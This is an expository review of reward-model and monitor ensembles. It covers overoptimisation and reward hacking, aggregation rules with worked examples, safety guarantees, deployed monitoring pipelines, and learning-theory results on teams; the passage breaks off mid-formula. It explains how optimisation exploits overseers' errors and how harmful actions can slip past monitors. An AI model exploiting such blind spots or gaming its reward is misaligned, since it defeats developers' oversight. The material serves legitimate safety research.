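# Whether an ensemble of reward models or monitors can be robust when only one member is correct

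## What it means for one member of an ensemble to be correct

Developers of AI systems use learned models to judge what those systems produce and do. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs, and developers use the scores to train a system or to select among its outputs. A monitor is a model that reviews another system's actions and flags those it classifies as harmful. Both are overseers, as are language models that judge quality in automatic evaluation. An ensemble is a group of overseers, called its members, with an aggregation rule that combines their verdicts into one.

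Overseers make mistakes, and the usual reason for combining several is that their mistakes may differ. If most members are correct on most cases, a vote or an average does well. What an ensemble can achieve is much less clear when only one member is correct and nobody knows which. The answer depends a good deal on what "correct" means, because "one member is correct" can refer to at least three different assumptions.

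### How optimisation finds an overseer's mistakes

A reward model scores the outputs of a system called the policy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) lists the main ways to use these scores. Developers can use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its outputs score higher, or they can train the policy to imitate high-scoring outputs. They can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and returns the highest-scoring one.

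All of these push towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Overoptimisation is the stage at which a policy's score on a learned reward still rises while its true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking its gold score.

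The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and drawing more samples beyond that point makes the chosen output worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

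Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the effect as a winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is likely to have overestimated the item, and the highest-scoring of many responses is likely to have a score above its true value. The curse alone doesn't make true value decline, however. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Expected true value then rises with the score, but more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the true values do, it rises by half a point for each extra point of score. For true value to fall, the errors must be distributed differently, for instance with a few unusual outputs that the model overrates enormously. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning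 point as optimisation grows stronger. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

One remedy is more preference data, but it works slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gain in true reward that M comparisons can support and find that it cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Each doubling of the data therefore supports only about 0.7 more units of divergence. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. The bound holds however one turns the comparisons into a reward, so within this model it covers ensembles too: five reward models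 trained on the same comparisons cannot get more out of them than the comparisons contain. Whatever else an ensemble adds has to come from differences in what its members knew beforehand, or from different data.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and escalate suspicious cases to more elaborate automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate monitor for long-running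 sessions that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user may resume the session after a false alarm.

The classifiers and investigators form a chain rather than an ensemble whose members each judge every case. Later stages examine what earlier ones pass on, so a case missed at the start may never reach the better investigator. The winner's curse also applies to monitors, because developers who train or select a system for raising no flags favour both harmless actions and harmful ones that the monitor overlooks.

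### Scores have no natural zero

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects these choices to scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Here R(a) and R(b) are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

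The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 8 and 6 predict the same choices as scores of 108 and 106. Because the two responses in a comparison always share a prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". This hardly matters with a single reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

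Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the members of an ensemble add different constants to their scores, a median or minimum over those scores is meaningless, since a 6 from one member may correspond to a 26 from another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) writes each member's score as the sum of the true quality, an offset that the member applies to the whole prompt, and an error specific to the response. Only the error can change which response a member ranks first. Offsets also don't change how responses rank by average score, because each offset shifts the average of every response to the prompt by the same amount, but they can change how responses rank by minimum score. Reward models trained on ratings of single outputs, such as ratings of toxicity or factual accuracy, don't have this problem, and neither do monitors that answer yes or no.

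### Rules for combining verdicts

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k that k members give to an output. The first is to take the mean. The second is the lowest-score rule, also known as worst-case optimisation, which takes the smallest score. The third takes the mean minus λ times the variance, so an output loses points when the members disagree about it. The developer chooses λ. Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median and a version of the penalty that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

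These rules look like separate inventions, but most of them belong to one family. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the members with low scores and who pays a price, set by a number β, for departing from equal weights. The resulting score is

−β log(average of exp(−Rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, the adversary has no effect and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. Between these extremes, a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates the formula, and matches it exactly if the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution. The choice of rule therefore reflects how wrong one expects the members to be.

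For verdicts without a scale, the natural rule is a majority vote. To compare two responses, for example, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled eight answers from a language model for each order of presentation and took the majority. This reduces random variation and the effect of presentation order, but all sixteen votes came from the same model, so the majority will repeat any mistake the model makes consistently.

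An ensemble of monitors can also use the any-flag rule, which stops an action if at least one monitor flags it. If each monitor flags an action when its score falls below a common threshold, this is the lowest-score rule in another form, because at least one monitor flags the action exactly when the lowest score is below the threshold. Similarly, a majority of an odd number of monitors flags an action exactly when the median score is below the threshold.

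### Three things that "one member is correct" can mean

Let V(y) be the true value of an output y, on a scale that all members share, and let Rᵢ(y) be the score that member i gives it.

The strongest assumption is that one fixed member i is correct, meaning that Rᵢ(y) = V(y) for every y, although nobody knows which member it is.

Case-by-case correctness means that for every y, some member i has Rᵢ(y) = V(y), but that member may differ from one y to another. An ensemble with one member that is correct for every y also meets this condition.

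The weakest assumption is that for every y, some member i has Rᵢ(y) ≤ V(y), meaning that at least one member does not overrate y. Case-by-case correctness implies this, because a score equal to the true value does not exceed it. Coste and colleagues assume only this when they argue that the lowest-score rule prevents overoptimisation.

Neither implication holds in reverse, and an ensemble can satisfy the weaker assumptions while being useless. If one monitor flags every action and another flags none, one of them is right in every case. The pair therefore satisfies case-by-case correctness, but its verdicts give no information about which actions are harmful. Similarly, a reward model that gives every output a score of minus 1,000 is never right if no output is truly that bad, but it also never overrates an output, so including it in an ensemble satisfies the weakest assumption. The lowest-score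 rule would then rate all outputs equally, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

Assuming that the same member is always correct is more informative than assuming only that some member is correct in each case. If the same member is always correct, learning the truth about a past case rules out every member that got it wrong. This doesn't work if the correct member can change from case to case, because a member that was wrong before may be the only one that is right in a later case.

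All three assumptions cover every case, including any that optimisation produces, which can look quite unlike the data on which developers test a reward model. Real reward models are far from always right, even on ordinary data; those of Coste and colleagues reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons. In practice, a member can only be right to within some tolerance, so the assumptions are best read as idealisations.

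### A worked example

Suppose a policy can respond to a prompt with A, B or C, whose true values are 8, 6 and 1. Member 1 scores all three correctly, so the strongest assumption holds. Members 2 and 3 both score C 19 points too high, and member 3 also scores A too low.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8 | 6 | 1 | A |
| Member 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 | A |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 20 | C |
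| Member 3 | 3 | 6 | 20 | C |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 13.7 | C |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 20 | C |
| Lowest score | 3 | 6 | 1 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.7 | 6 | −26.4 | B |

The mean, the median and a two-to-one majority vote all choose C, the worst response, so the correct member doesn't change the outcome under any of them. The lowest-score rule chooses B. This is safe because B is worth the 6 points the rule gives it, but B is 2 points worse than the best response. The rule falls short because it treats member 3's mistakenly low score for A the same way as member 1's correctly low score for C.

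The any-flag rule gives the same result. If the members were monitors that flagged any response they scored below 5, member 3 would flag A, member 1 would flag C, and only B would pass. A majority rule would pass all three responses, since none gets more than one flag.

The example also counts against a literal reading of Coste and colleagues' claim. A policy that moves from A to B raises its lowest score from 3 to 6 while its true value drops from 8 to 6. This is small-scale overoptimisation, and it occurs even though the ensemble has a fully correct member. Using the lowest score does prevent the much larger fall to C.

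The variance penalty also picks B if λ is above roughly 0.1, and picks C if λ is smaller. At λ = ½ the penalty lowers C's score to −26.4, even though every member gives C at least 1. Hahami and colleagues warn that this can happen. Their exact formula, at the corresponding β = 1, gives C a far more reasonable score of 2.1 and still picks B.

Adding 20 to each of member 1's scores makes them 28, 26 and 21. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, member 1 still predicts the same preferences and would still choose A. But the lowest scores of A, B and C are now 3, 6 and 20, so the lowest-score rule chooses C. Even a member that ranks the responses perfectly doesn't help this rule if its scores have the wrong offset.

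Subtracting each member's own average over the three responses does not fix the problem. The lowest adjusted scores for A, B and C become −6.7, −5 and −4, so C wins again. Members 2 and 3 each give C a score of 20, which raises their averages and so lowers their adjusted scores for A and B. If the averages are taken over A and B alone, the lowest scores are −1.5, −1 and −6, and the rule picks B again. This suggests that the baseline should come from ordinary responses, not from a set that includes outputs which exploit the members' errors.

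Most methods in the literature use data to set a common zero for the reward models. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average score is zero, but they use one constant for the whole model, so differences between prompts remain. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a prompt-specific term, computed from responses in the dataset, from every member's score before taking the minimum. None of these methods guarantees a common zero on outputs far from the data.

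### Three answers

There are three answers to whether such an ensemble can be trusted. The first is that developers can act on the lowest score, which loses some quality but protects against any output that at least one member does not overrate. The second, from learning theory, is that no rule can in general recover the truth when the correct members are a minority that nobody can identify. The third is that developers should treat disagreement among the members as a reason to consult an outside source of truth, such as a test that runs the code or a human who investigates the case.

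The choice between them depends on three disputed questions. The first is whether any reward model stays correct once a policy optimises against all of them together. Coste and colleagues found no overoptimisation under the cautious rules in best-of-n sampling, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues found bad outputs that every member scored too highly. The second is whether the members' own scores can reveal an error that all of them share. The third, which matters most to a developer with a limited budget, is whether several overseers do better than the best single one.

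## The case for acting on the lowest score

A cautious developer has reason to worry more about a reward model overrating bad outputs than underrating good ones. If the model underrates a good output, another output takes its place, and the loss is the difference in value between the two. If it overrates a bad output, optimisation produces more of that output. The lowest-score rule is appealing because, as Coste and colleagues argue, it protects against overrating as long as one member does not overrate. The mean gives no such protection, because a single faulty member can raise it even if all the others are accurate.

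### Proof of the guarantee

Let m(y) be the lowest score that any member gives to output y, and V(y) its true value, with all scores on a shared scale. Write E_π for the average over the outputs of a policy π. Suppose that for every output the policy can produce, some member i does not overrate it. Then

m(y) ≤ Rᵢ(y) ≤ V(y)

The first inequality holds because m(y) is the lowest score, and the second is the assumption. Since m(y) ≤ V(y) for every output, the same is true of the averages:

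E_π[V] ≥ E_π[m]

If at least one member does not overrate any given output, the policy's expected true value is at least its expected lowest score. That member can differ from one output to the next, and the other members' errors can be of any size.

The guarantee holds for any policy that meets the assumption, no matter how heavily that policy was optimised, whereas test accuracy only measures how a reward model performs on the test data.

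Small violations of the assumption do little harm. If the best member on each output overrates it by at most ε, the floor drops by ε. If the assumption fails on a share δ of the outputs, and the lowest score there exceeds the true value by at most B, the floor drops by δB. For example, if δ is 1% and B is 100 points, the floor drops by one point. But a developer cannot rely on a δ measured on the starting policy, because optimisation favours the outputs on which the assumption fails.

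A similar argument limits how much value caution can lose. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest expected lowest score, and π* the policy with the highest expected true value. Then

E_π̂[V] ≥ E_π̂[m] ≥ E_π*[m]

so π̂ falls short of π* by at most E_π*[V − m], the average amount by which the lowest score underrates the best policy's outputs. In the earlier worked example, the best response, A, has a true value of 8 and a lowest score of 3. The bound is 5 points, and the actual loss from choosing B was 2. Members can underrate mediocre outputs as badly as they like without affecting this bound.

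*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) proves a similar result for a developer who has an inaccurate simulator of an environment and knows a limit on its errors. If the developer trusts the simulator, the bound on the loss depends on the largest error anywhere, whereas optimising for the worst case gives a bound that depends only on errors in the situations the best policy visits.

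The guarantee is only a lower bound, so true value can still fall while the lowest score rises, as in the earlier move from A to B. But if a developer knows the starting policy's true value, perhaps from human ratings, then a new policy whose expected lowest score exceeds that value must be better. Chow and colleagues use this test in one of their algorithms, which keeps the existing policy if the cautious one fails.

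### One worst case for each output, or one for the whole policy

The lowest-score rule takes the lowest score for each output and then averages those scores over the policy's outputs. A developer could instead average each member's scores over the outputs and then take the lowest average. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, call maximising this second quantity robust-reward control. They describe it as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the reward function. The adversary must pick one reward function for everything the policy does, whereas under the lowest-score rule it could pick a different one for every output.

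That extra freedom makes the lowest-score rule at least as cautious. Since m(y) never exceeds any member's score, its average never exceeds any member's average:

E_π[m] ≤ min over i of E_π[Rᵢ]

The lowest of the members' average scores is a valid lower bound on a policy's true average if one fixed member is always correct, because it cannot exceed that member's average. It can be too high if different members are correct on different outputs. Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often. Member 1 scores them 0 and 10, and member 2 scores them 10 and 0. Both members' averages are 5, while the average of the lowest score on each output is 0. If member 1 is always correct, the true average is 5, and the average of the lowest scores is 5 points too low. If each member is correct only where it gives a 0, the true average is 0, and the lowest average is 5 points too high. The scores are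 identical in both situations, so the developer has to choose between the two methods on other grounds.

The policy-level version also favors randomness. Eysenbach and Levine compare it to rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any player who always makes the same move. In the worked example, the policy that maximizes the lowest average score from any member gives response A about 79% of the time and response C, the worst of the three, about 21% of the time. Its expected true value is 6.5, against 6 for always choosing B. Member 3 underrates A and overrates C, so the policy must sometimes choose C to raise that member's average.

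Half a point might justify an occasional poor answer from a chatbot, but not an irreversible action one time in five. For such actions, the per-output version is the right one to use, even if the same member is always correct.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, prefer the policy-level version and suggest that taking the worst case at every step or trajectory may be too pessimistic. In their example, an expert takes the top of two routes, which earns 100 under one possible reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every candidate reward, keeps the top route because the bottom one does worse under the first reward. Huang and colleagues choose the bottom route because its worst case is 90 instead of 70. This choice earns 10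 less if the first reward is correct and 20 more if the second is.

Each route has a single outcome here, so the lowest-score rule makes the same choice. This is about the strongest case for using the minimum, because a small loss under one reward brings a larger gain under the other.

### Comparing improvements instead of scores

The route example works because the two rewards share a scale. In the model of Huang and colleagues, every reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, with weights between −1 and 1. Reward models trained on comparisons do not share a scale or even a zero point. This matters because subtracting 30 from every score under reward 1 would reverse the choice of route.

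| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Lowest | Lowest after subtracting 30 from reward 1 | Smallest gain over the top route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | −10 |

Differences in scale cause a similar problem. If one member's scores run from −1 to 1 and the others' run from −100 to 100, the lowest score will almost always come from the first member for good outputs and almost never for bad ones.

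The last column of the table shows the repair, which is to compare each policy with a baseline, such as the system already in use. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement. They work with uncertainty about how an environment responds to actions and say that the extension to uncertain rewards is straightforward. For an ensemble of reward models with a baseline policy π_B, the objective is to maximise

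min over i of (E_π[Rᵢ] − E_π_B[Rᵢ])

The baseline's improvement over itself is zero under every member, so the maximum cannot be negative. A policy that attains the maximum therefore scores at least as high as the baseline under every member, including the correct one. Suppose the correct member's score is aV + c, where V is the true value, a is a positive constant, and c may vary with the prompt. Both policies answer the same prompts, so c cancels, and the correct member's measured improvement is a times the true improvement. Because a is positive, the true improvement cannot be negative either, and the new policy is no worse than the baseline.

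This works for any constant and any positive scale, even if nobody knows which member is correct. The scales can still affect which improving policy the objective selects.

In the route example, the repair keeps the expert's route because the bottom route is worse under reward 1. This agrees with apprenticeship learning and disagrees with Huang and colleagues. If the two rewards share units, the repair gives up a gain of 20 points under reward 2 to avoid a loss of 10 under reward 1, which is a missed opportunity. If they don't, there is no basis for saying that the 20 points outweigh the 10, and the scores can support nothing stronger than "never worse than the expert".

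Judging a policy by its smallest improvement over a baseline can also be less conservative than judging it by its lowest score. Suppose a new policy scores 55 under one model and 85 under another, while the baseline scores 50 and 80. The new policy is better by 5 under both models. But a developer who knows the baseline's true value is 80, and tests the new policy by comparing its worst case of 55 with that value, would reject the new policy. Chow and colleagues point out this flaw in the test.

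They also consider a task with two parts, only one of which the simulator models well. The plain worst-case method may reject the new policy for the whole task because of the badly modelled part. Maximising the smallest improvement lets the developer use the new policy in the well-modelled part and the baseline in the other. In their simulation of customers using an online system, this approach improved substantially on the baseline even with few samples, whereas trusting the simulator did much worse than the baseline. The equivalent for an ensemble of reward models is to change the policy's behaviour only on prompts where the members agree.

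Choosing actions at random can also improve the worst-case expected result. Petrik and colleagues construct a case with two actions and two possible models of the environment. The first action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, and the second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of ½. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The difficulty comes from searching a large set of possible environments for the worst one. With five reward models and a fixed environment, finding the worst case only requires comparing five numbers.

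The guarantee requires the correct member to get the relative sizes of the differences between responses right, as well as their ranking. Suppose the baseline always gives a response worth 5, and a new policy gives responses worth 6 and 0 equally often. A member that scores these responses 5, 6 and 4.9 respectively ranks them correctly, but its average score rises by 0.45 under the new policy, while the true average falls by 2.

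A stricter rule avoids this by working one response at a time. It keeps the baseline's response unless every member scores the new one higher. Each replacement is then an improvement if at least one member ranks that pair correctly, and it can be a different member for each pair. The rule uses only rankings, so added constants, different scales and distorted gaps between scores don't affect it. The drawback is that a single member can block a replacement even when all the others rank the new response higher.

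### When no choice is safe enough

Even when a cautious choice is the best one available, it can still be too risky. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study problems in which the available feedback fits many different reward functions. They write that most existing methods pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were true, without estimating how much worse the results could be if it is wrong. A developer with a single reward model is in much the same position.

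Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the whole set. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If it is greater than the developer can tolerate, no option offers the required guarantee, and the developer must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

If the loss is the shortfall from the best route under each reward, the top route loses 20 under reward 2 and the bottom route loses 10 under reward 1. Taking the top route a third of the time keeps the expected loss under either reward to about 6.7, and no other mixture has a lower worst-case expected loss. A developer who can tolerate a loss of only 5 therefore cannot guarantee staying within that limit using these two rewards, whatever rule combines them.

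Constants also cancel from this loss, because it compares each choice with the best available choice under the same reward. But it is a risky objective for reward models that overrate strange outputs. In the worked example, members 2 and 3 both give C a score of 20, so any other response involves a large loss by their scores. The worst-case losses are 17 for A, 14 for B and 7 for C, so minimising the worst-case loss selects C, the worst response. The guarantee that the loss is at most 7 holds, since C really is 7 points worse than A, but it is of little use. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because an overrated output doesn't become the standard for judging the others.

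### How one bad member can block every improvement

A single member that underrates a good output keeps its lowest score down, however highly the others rate it. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's conservatism can reduce performance. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one does not overrate a given output, but each addition can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A developer who adds members until it is almost certain that at least one is safe may end up with minimum scores too low to be useful.

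In the extreme case, the ensemble contains a reward R and its negative, −R. Let d be a policy's improvement over the baseline under R. Its improvement under −R is −d, and

min(d, −d) = −|d| ≤ 0

No policy can therefore guarantee an improvement on the baseline, even if R is exactly correct and every member except −R agrees with it. Rescaling −R by a positive number doesn't change this.

The same conflict arises with absolute scores. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for the first of two states and the other gives 1 point for the second, so that each is the negative of the other plus a constant. A policy that picks a state by coin toss has an expected score of half a point under either reward, and any other policy has a lower expected score under one of them.

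*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result, called a "no free lunch" theorem, without starting from a list of reward functions. The agent observes a reward that may be false, and nothing limits how the false reward relates to the true one. A policy's regret is the amount by which its total true reward falls short of the best possible total. Under the theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

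The proof pairs each possible environment with one in which the true reward at every step is 1 minus the original, while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Any increase in its total true reward in one environment is an equal decrease in the other, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals in the original environment. At least one regret is therefore at least half that gap.

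A set of possibilities this extreme can arise without anyone planning it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies the theorem to rewards inferred from human behaviour. If people may be irrational in arbitrary ways, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, so observation alone rules none of them out. A developer who assumes nothing about how human choices relate to human values would have to include every reward function to be sure that the ensemble contains the true one.

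In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider all rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. This set includes the negative of every reward in it. The single policy with the best worst-case reward is the one whose average features have the smallest norm. If each feature marks one state of the environment, this policy spreads its time as evenly as it can across the states, whether they are good or bad. Zahavy and colleagues improve on this by preparing several policies and choosing among them once the agent has observed the actual reward. While the reward is unknown, the agent would have no basis for choosing among them.

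Deadlock can also occur when no member's score is the exact negative of another's. If policies may randomise, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that no improvement can be guaranteed if and only if the baseline already maximises some weighted average of the members' scores. Suppose one member favours brevity, another favours detail, and the baseline maximises some weighted average of their scores. Any change then leaves at least one member's score no higher than before. This can happen even when both members are reasonable and one of them is correct.

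### Pruning the ensemble, or paying for safety

Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody would build an ensemble out of a reward model and its negative. Coste and colleagues trained their ensemble members on identical data, varying only the random initialisation of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Such models are unlikely to contradict one another on every comparison, and in those experiments the cautious rules usually improved quality. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns a set that contains every possible reward, so it does not show that five similar reward models will reject many good outputs. However, similar models are also more likely to overrate the same outputs.

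A more varied ensemble needs pruning. Huang and colleagues find the best policy for each candidate reward and keep the reward only if an expert's policy scores within ε of that best policy. Suppose the expert's response in the worked example is A, and ε is 5. Member 2 scores C 13 points above A, and member 3 scores it 17 points above, so both are dropped. This removes the overrating that made caution necessary and the underrating that made caution harmful. Only member 1 remains, and the rule now picks A, the best response.

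Dropping rewards that rate the expert poorly can also remove the correct member. In the route example, the expert falls 20 points short of the best route under reward 2. Huang and colleagues set ε to 25, which keeps both rewards. If ε were 15, reward 2 would be dropped and the choice would go back to the top route, which would lose 20 points if reward 2 was correct. The developer therefore needs a trustworthy upper limit on the expert's mistakes. Several experts can narrow the set further, even if they worked in different environments, as long as the same reward applies in all of them and the developer has such a limit for each expert.

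Huang and colleagues prove that the whole calculation takes polynomial time if the developer can find the exact best policy for any given reward. In their experiments, the resulting agent avoided states with potential negative effects and imitated the expert elsewhere. Finding the exact best policy is feasible in a small grid but not over all the texts a language model can write. A reward model would pass the check if its worst errors were in outputs nobody had found.

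The other reply is that caution can be worth the loss. Suppose caution loses g points per output on average, and that without it a share p of outputs would exploit some member's errors, losing L points each. Caution is worthwhile if pL is greater than g. For example, a rule that loses 2 points per output is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of 1,000 points in more than one output in 500. Optimisation raises p, so estimating p from the starting policy understates the benefit of caution.

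The strength of this argument depends largely on the baseline. If the existing system is good enough, we lose little by failing to improve on it, and the guarantee that the new policy is no worse is very valuable. If the alternative to a risky action is to stop work, g can be large, and for an ensemble of monitors under the any-flag rule, it includes the loss from every false alarm.

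## The case that no rule can replace an unidentified correct minority: the theory of team learning

The lowest-score rule reduces quality in return for safety. A more ambitious goal is to recover the correct member's verdicts, whichever member that is. Learning theorists have studied a closely related problem since around 1980. In *Aggregating Inductive Expertise*, Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1986) describe a laboratory director who receives theories from three scientists. The scientists study the same data without consulting one another. The director must eventually settle on a correct theory, knowing only that at least two of the scientists will do so.

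How hard this is depends mostly on how many of the scientists are correct. If a majority are correct, the director can succeed on many kinds of data. If the correct ones may be a minority, there are teams for which no rule succeeds, even one with access to all the data and the full workings of each scientist.

### Gold's model of learning

The theory uses a model that E. M. Gold published in 1967. An unknown function f maps whole numbers to whole numbers and is computable, meaning that some program calculates f(x) for every x. A learner is an algorithm that receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … one at a time. After each value it may output a program as its current conjecture about f.

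Gold defined two kinds of success. In learning in the limit, the learner may change its program any finite number of times but must eventually settle on one that computes f. Nobody needs to know when it has settled. In finite learning, the learner may wait any finite amount of time but outputs only one program, which must compute f.

One learner can learn, in the limit, every function that has only finitely many nonzero values. After each new value, it outputs a program that repeats the values received so far and then gives 0 forever. Once the last nonzero value has arrived, this program is correct and never changes. A finite learner can't learn all of these functions, because another nonzero value may always follow its answer.

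A learner learns a class of functions if it succeeds on every function in the class. An [m, n] team consists of n learners that receive the same data, and it learns a class if at least m of them succeed on each function. The successful members may differ from one function to another. The team's success ratio is m/n.

Once a learner settles on a correct program for a given function, it is right about every input from then on. Gold's model therefore resembles the strongest of the three assumptions about ensembles, that one fixed member is always correct, except that the member may take time to become correct. A rule that fails under this assumption will do no better when the correct member changes from case to case.

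A program can go wrong by returning a wrong value or by running forever on some input. Ambainis writes in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey of the field, that the second kind of error causes most of the trouble. The data eventually expose a wrong value, but they never expose a program that runs forever, because at any moment it might just be slow.

### Two learners that no single learner can replace

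Programs can be numbered, so a function's value can be the number of a program. A function f is self-naming if f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. Learner A learns every self-naming function by reading f(0), outputting the program with that number and never changing its answer. Learner B is the one described above for functions that are zero almost everywhere. Together they form a [1, 2] team for both classes, because on every function in either class, at least one of them succeeds.

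No single learner can learn both classes. This is an instance of the non-union theorem, which holds that two classes can each be learnable while their union is not. *Team and Probabilistic Learning*, a textbook chapter, credits the theorem to L. Blum and M. Blum.

To see why, suppose that a single learner M did handle both. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own number and use it in its calculations. That makes it possible to write a program, with number e, that computes a function f designed to defeat M. It sets f(0) = e and then repeats these steps:

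1. Take the values chosen so far and imagine that only zeros follow. The resulting function is zero almost everywhere, so M must learn it. After enough zeros, M will therefore hold a program that gives 0 as the next value.
2. Simulate M on longer and longer runs of zeros until this happens.
3. Add those zeros to f, and make the next value 1.

Every search in step 2 ends, so f is defined everywhere, and f is self-naming because f(0) = e. But in every round, M's program gives 0 at a point where f gives 1, so M is wrong infinitely often on a function it was supposed to learn.

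The argument also rules out any way of combining A and B. Any combining rule, together with copies of both learners, is a single learner, so the proof applies to it. Osherson and colleagues draw this conclusion for [1, 2] teams in general. Knowing the members' code or checking their programs against the data doesn't help.

Two obvious rules fail. The first uses A's program until the data contradict it, and B's afterwards. Suppose the function is 7, 0, 0, 0, … and program number 7 returns 7 on input 0 but runs forever on every other input. The data never contradict program 7, so the rule never switches to B's program. The second rule switches to B's program when A's takes too long, and switches back if A's eventually gives the right answers. This rule works on 7, 0, 0, 0, …, but some self-naming functions have slow programs that make it switch back and forth forever.

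The theorem shows that every rule fails on at least one function, but that function may differ from rule to rule, and a given rule may fail only rarely.

### Larger teams and random choices

Adding members does not solve this problem. Smith (1982), in *The power of pluralism for automatic program synthesis*, proved that for every n, a team of n + 1 learners can learn some class that no team of n learners can, when each team needs only one member to succeed. This holds even if the smaller team's programs may be wrong on finitely many inputs. It follows that no general rule can reduce three candidates to two without ever losing the correct one.

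A single learner can imitate a team by choosing one member at random at the start and copying it. If m of the n members succeed, the imitation succeeds with probability m/n. According to Jain and Sharma's *Computational Limits on Team Identification of Languages*, Pitt showed that for functions a team can also imitate a single learner that uses randomness, so the two are essentially equivalent.

The power of a team learning functions in the limit therefore changes only when the guaranteed fraction of correct members, m/n, crosses 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If m/n is more than 1/(k + 1) and at most 1/k, the team can learn exactly what a team of k learners with one guaranteed success can. A team of 100 with 40 correct members can thus learn no more than a pair with one correct member. If 51 are correct, a single learner that is always correct can replace the team.

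### Why a correct majority is enough for functions

*On Aggregating Teams of Learning Machines*, by Jain and Sharma, attributes the threshold of 1/2 for learning functions in the limit to Pitt and Smith's *Probability and plurality for aggregations of learning machines* (1988). Above this threshold, a rule can combine the members.

Suppose that at least m of n learners are correct and that m is greater than n/2. At each moment, keep the m learners that have gone longest without changing their programs, and break ties by a fixed order. At least m learners eventually settle, while a learner that never settles keeps losing its place. So after some finite time the group stops changing and contains only learners that have settled. At most n − m learners fail altogether, which leaves at least

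m − (n − m) = 2m − n

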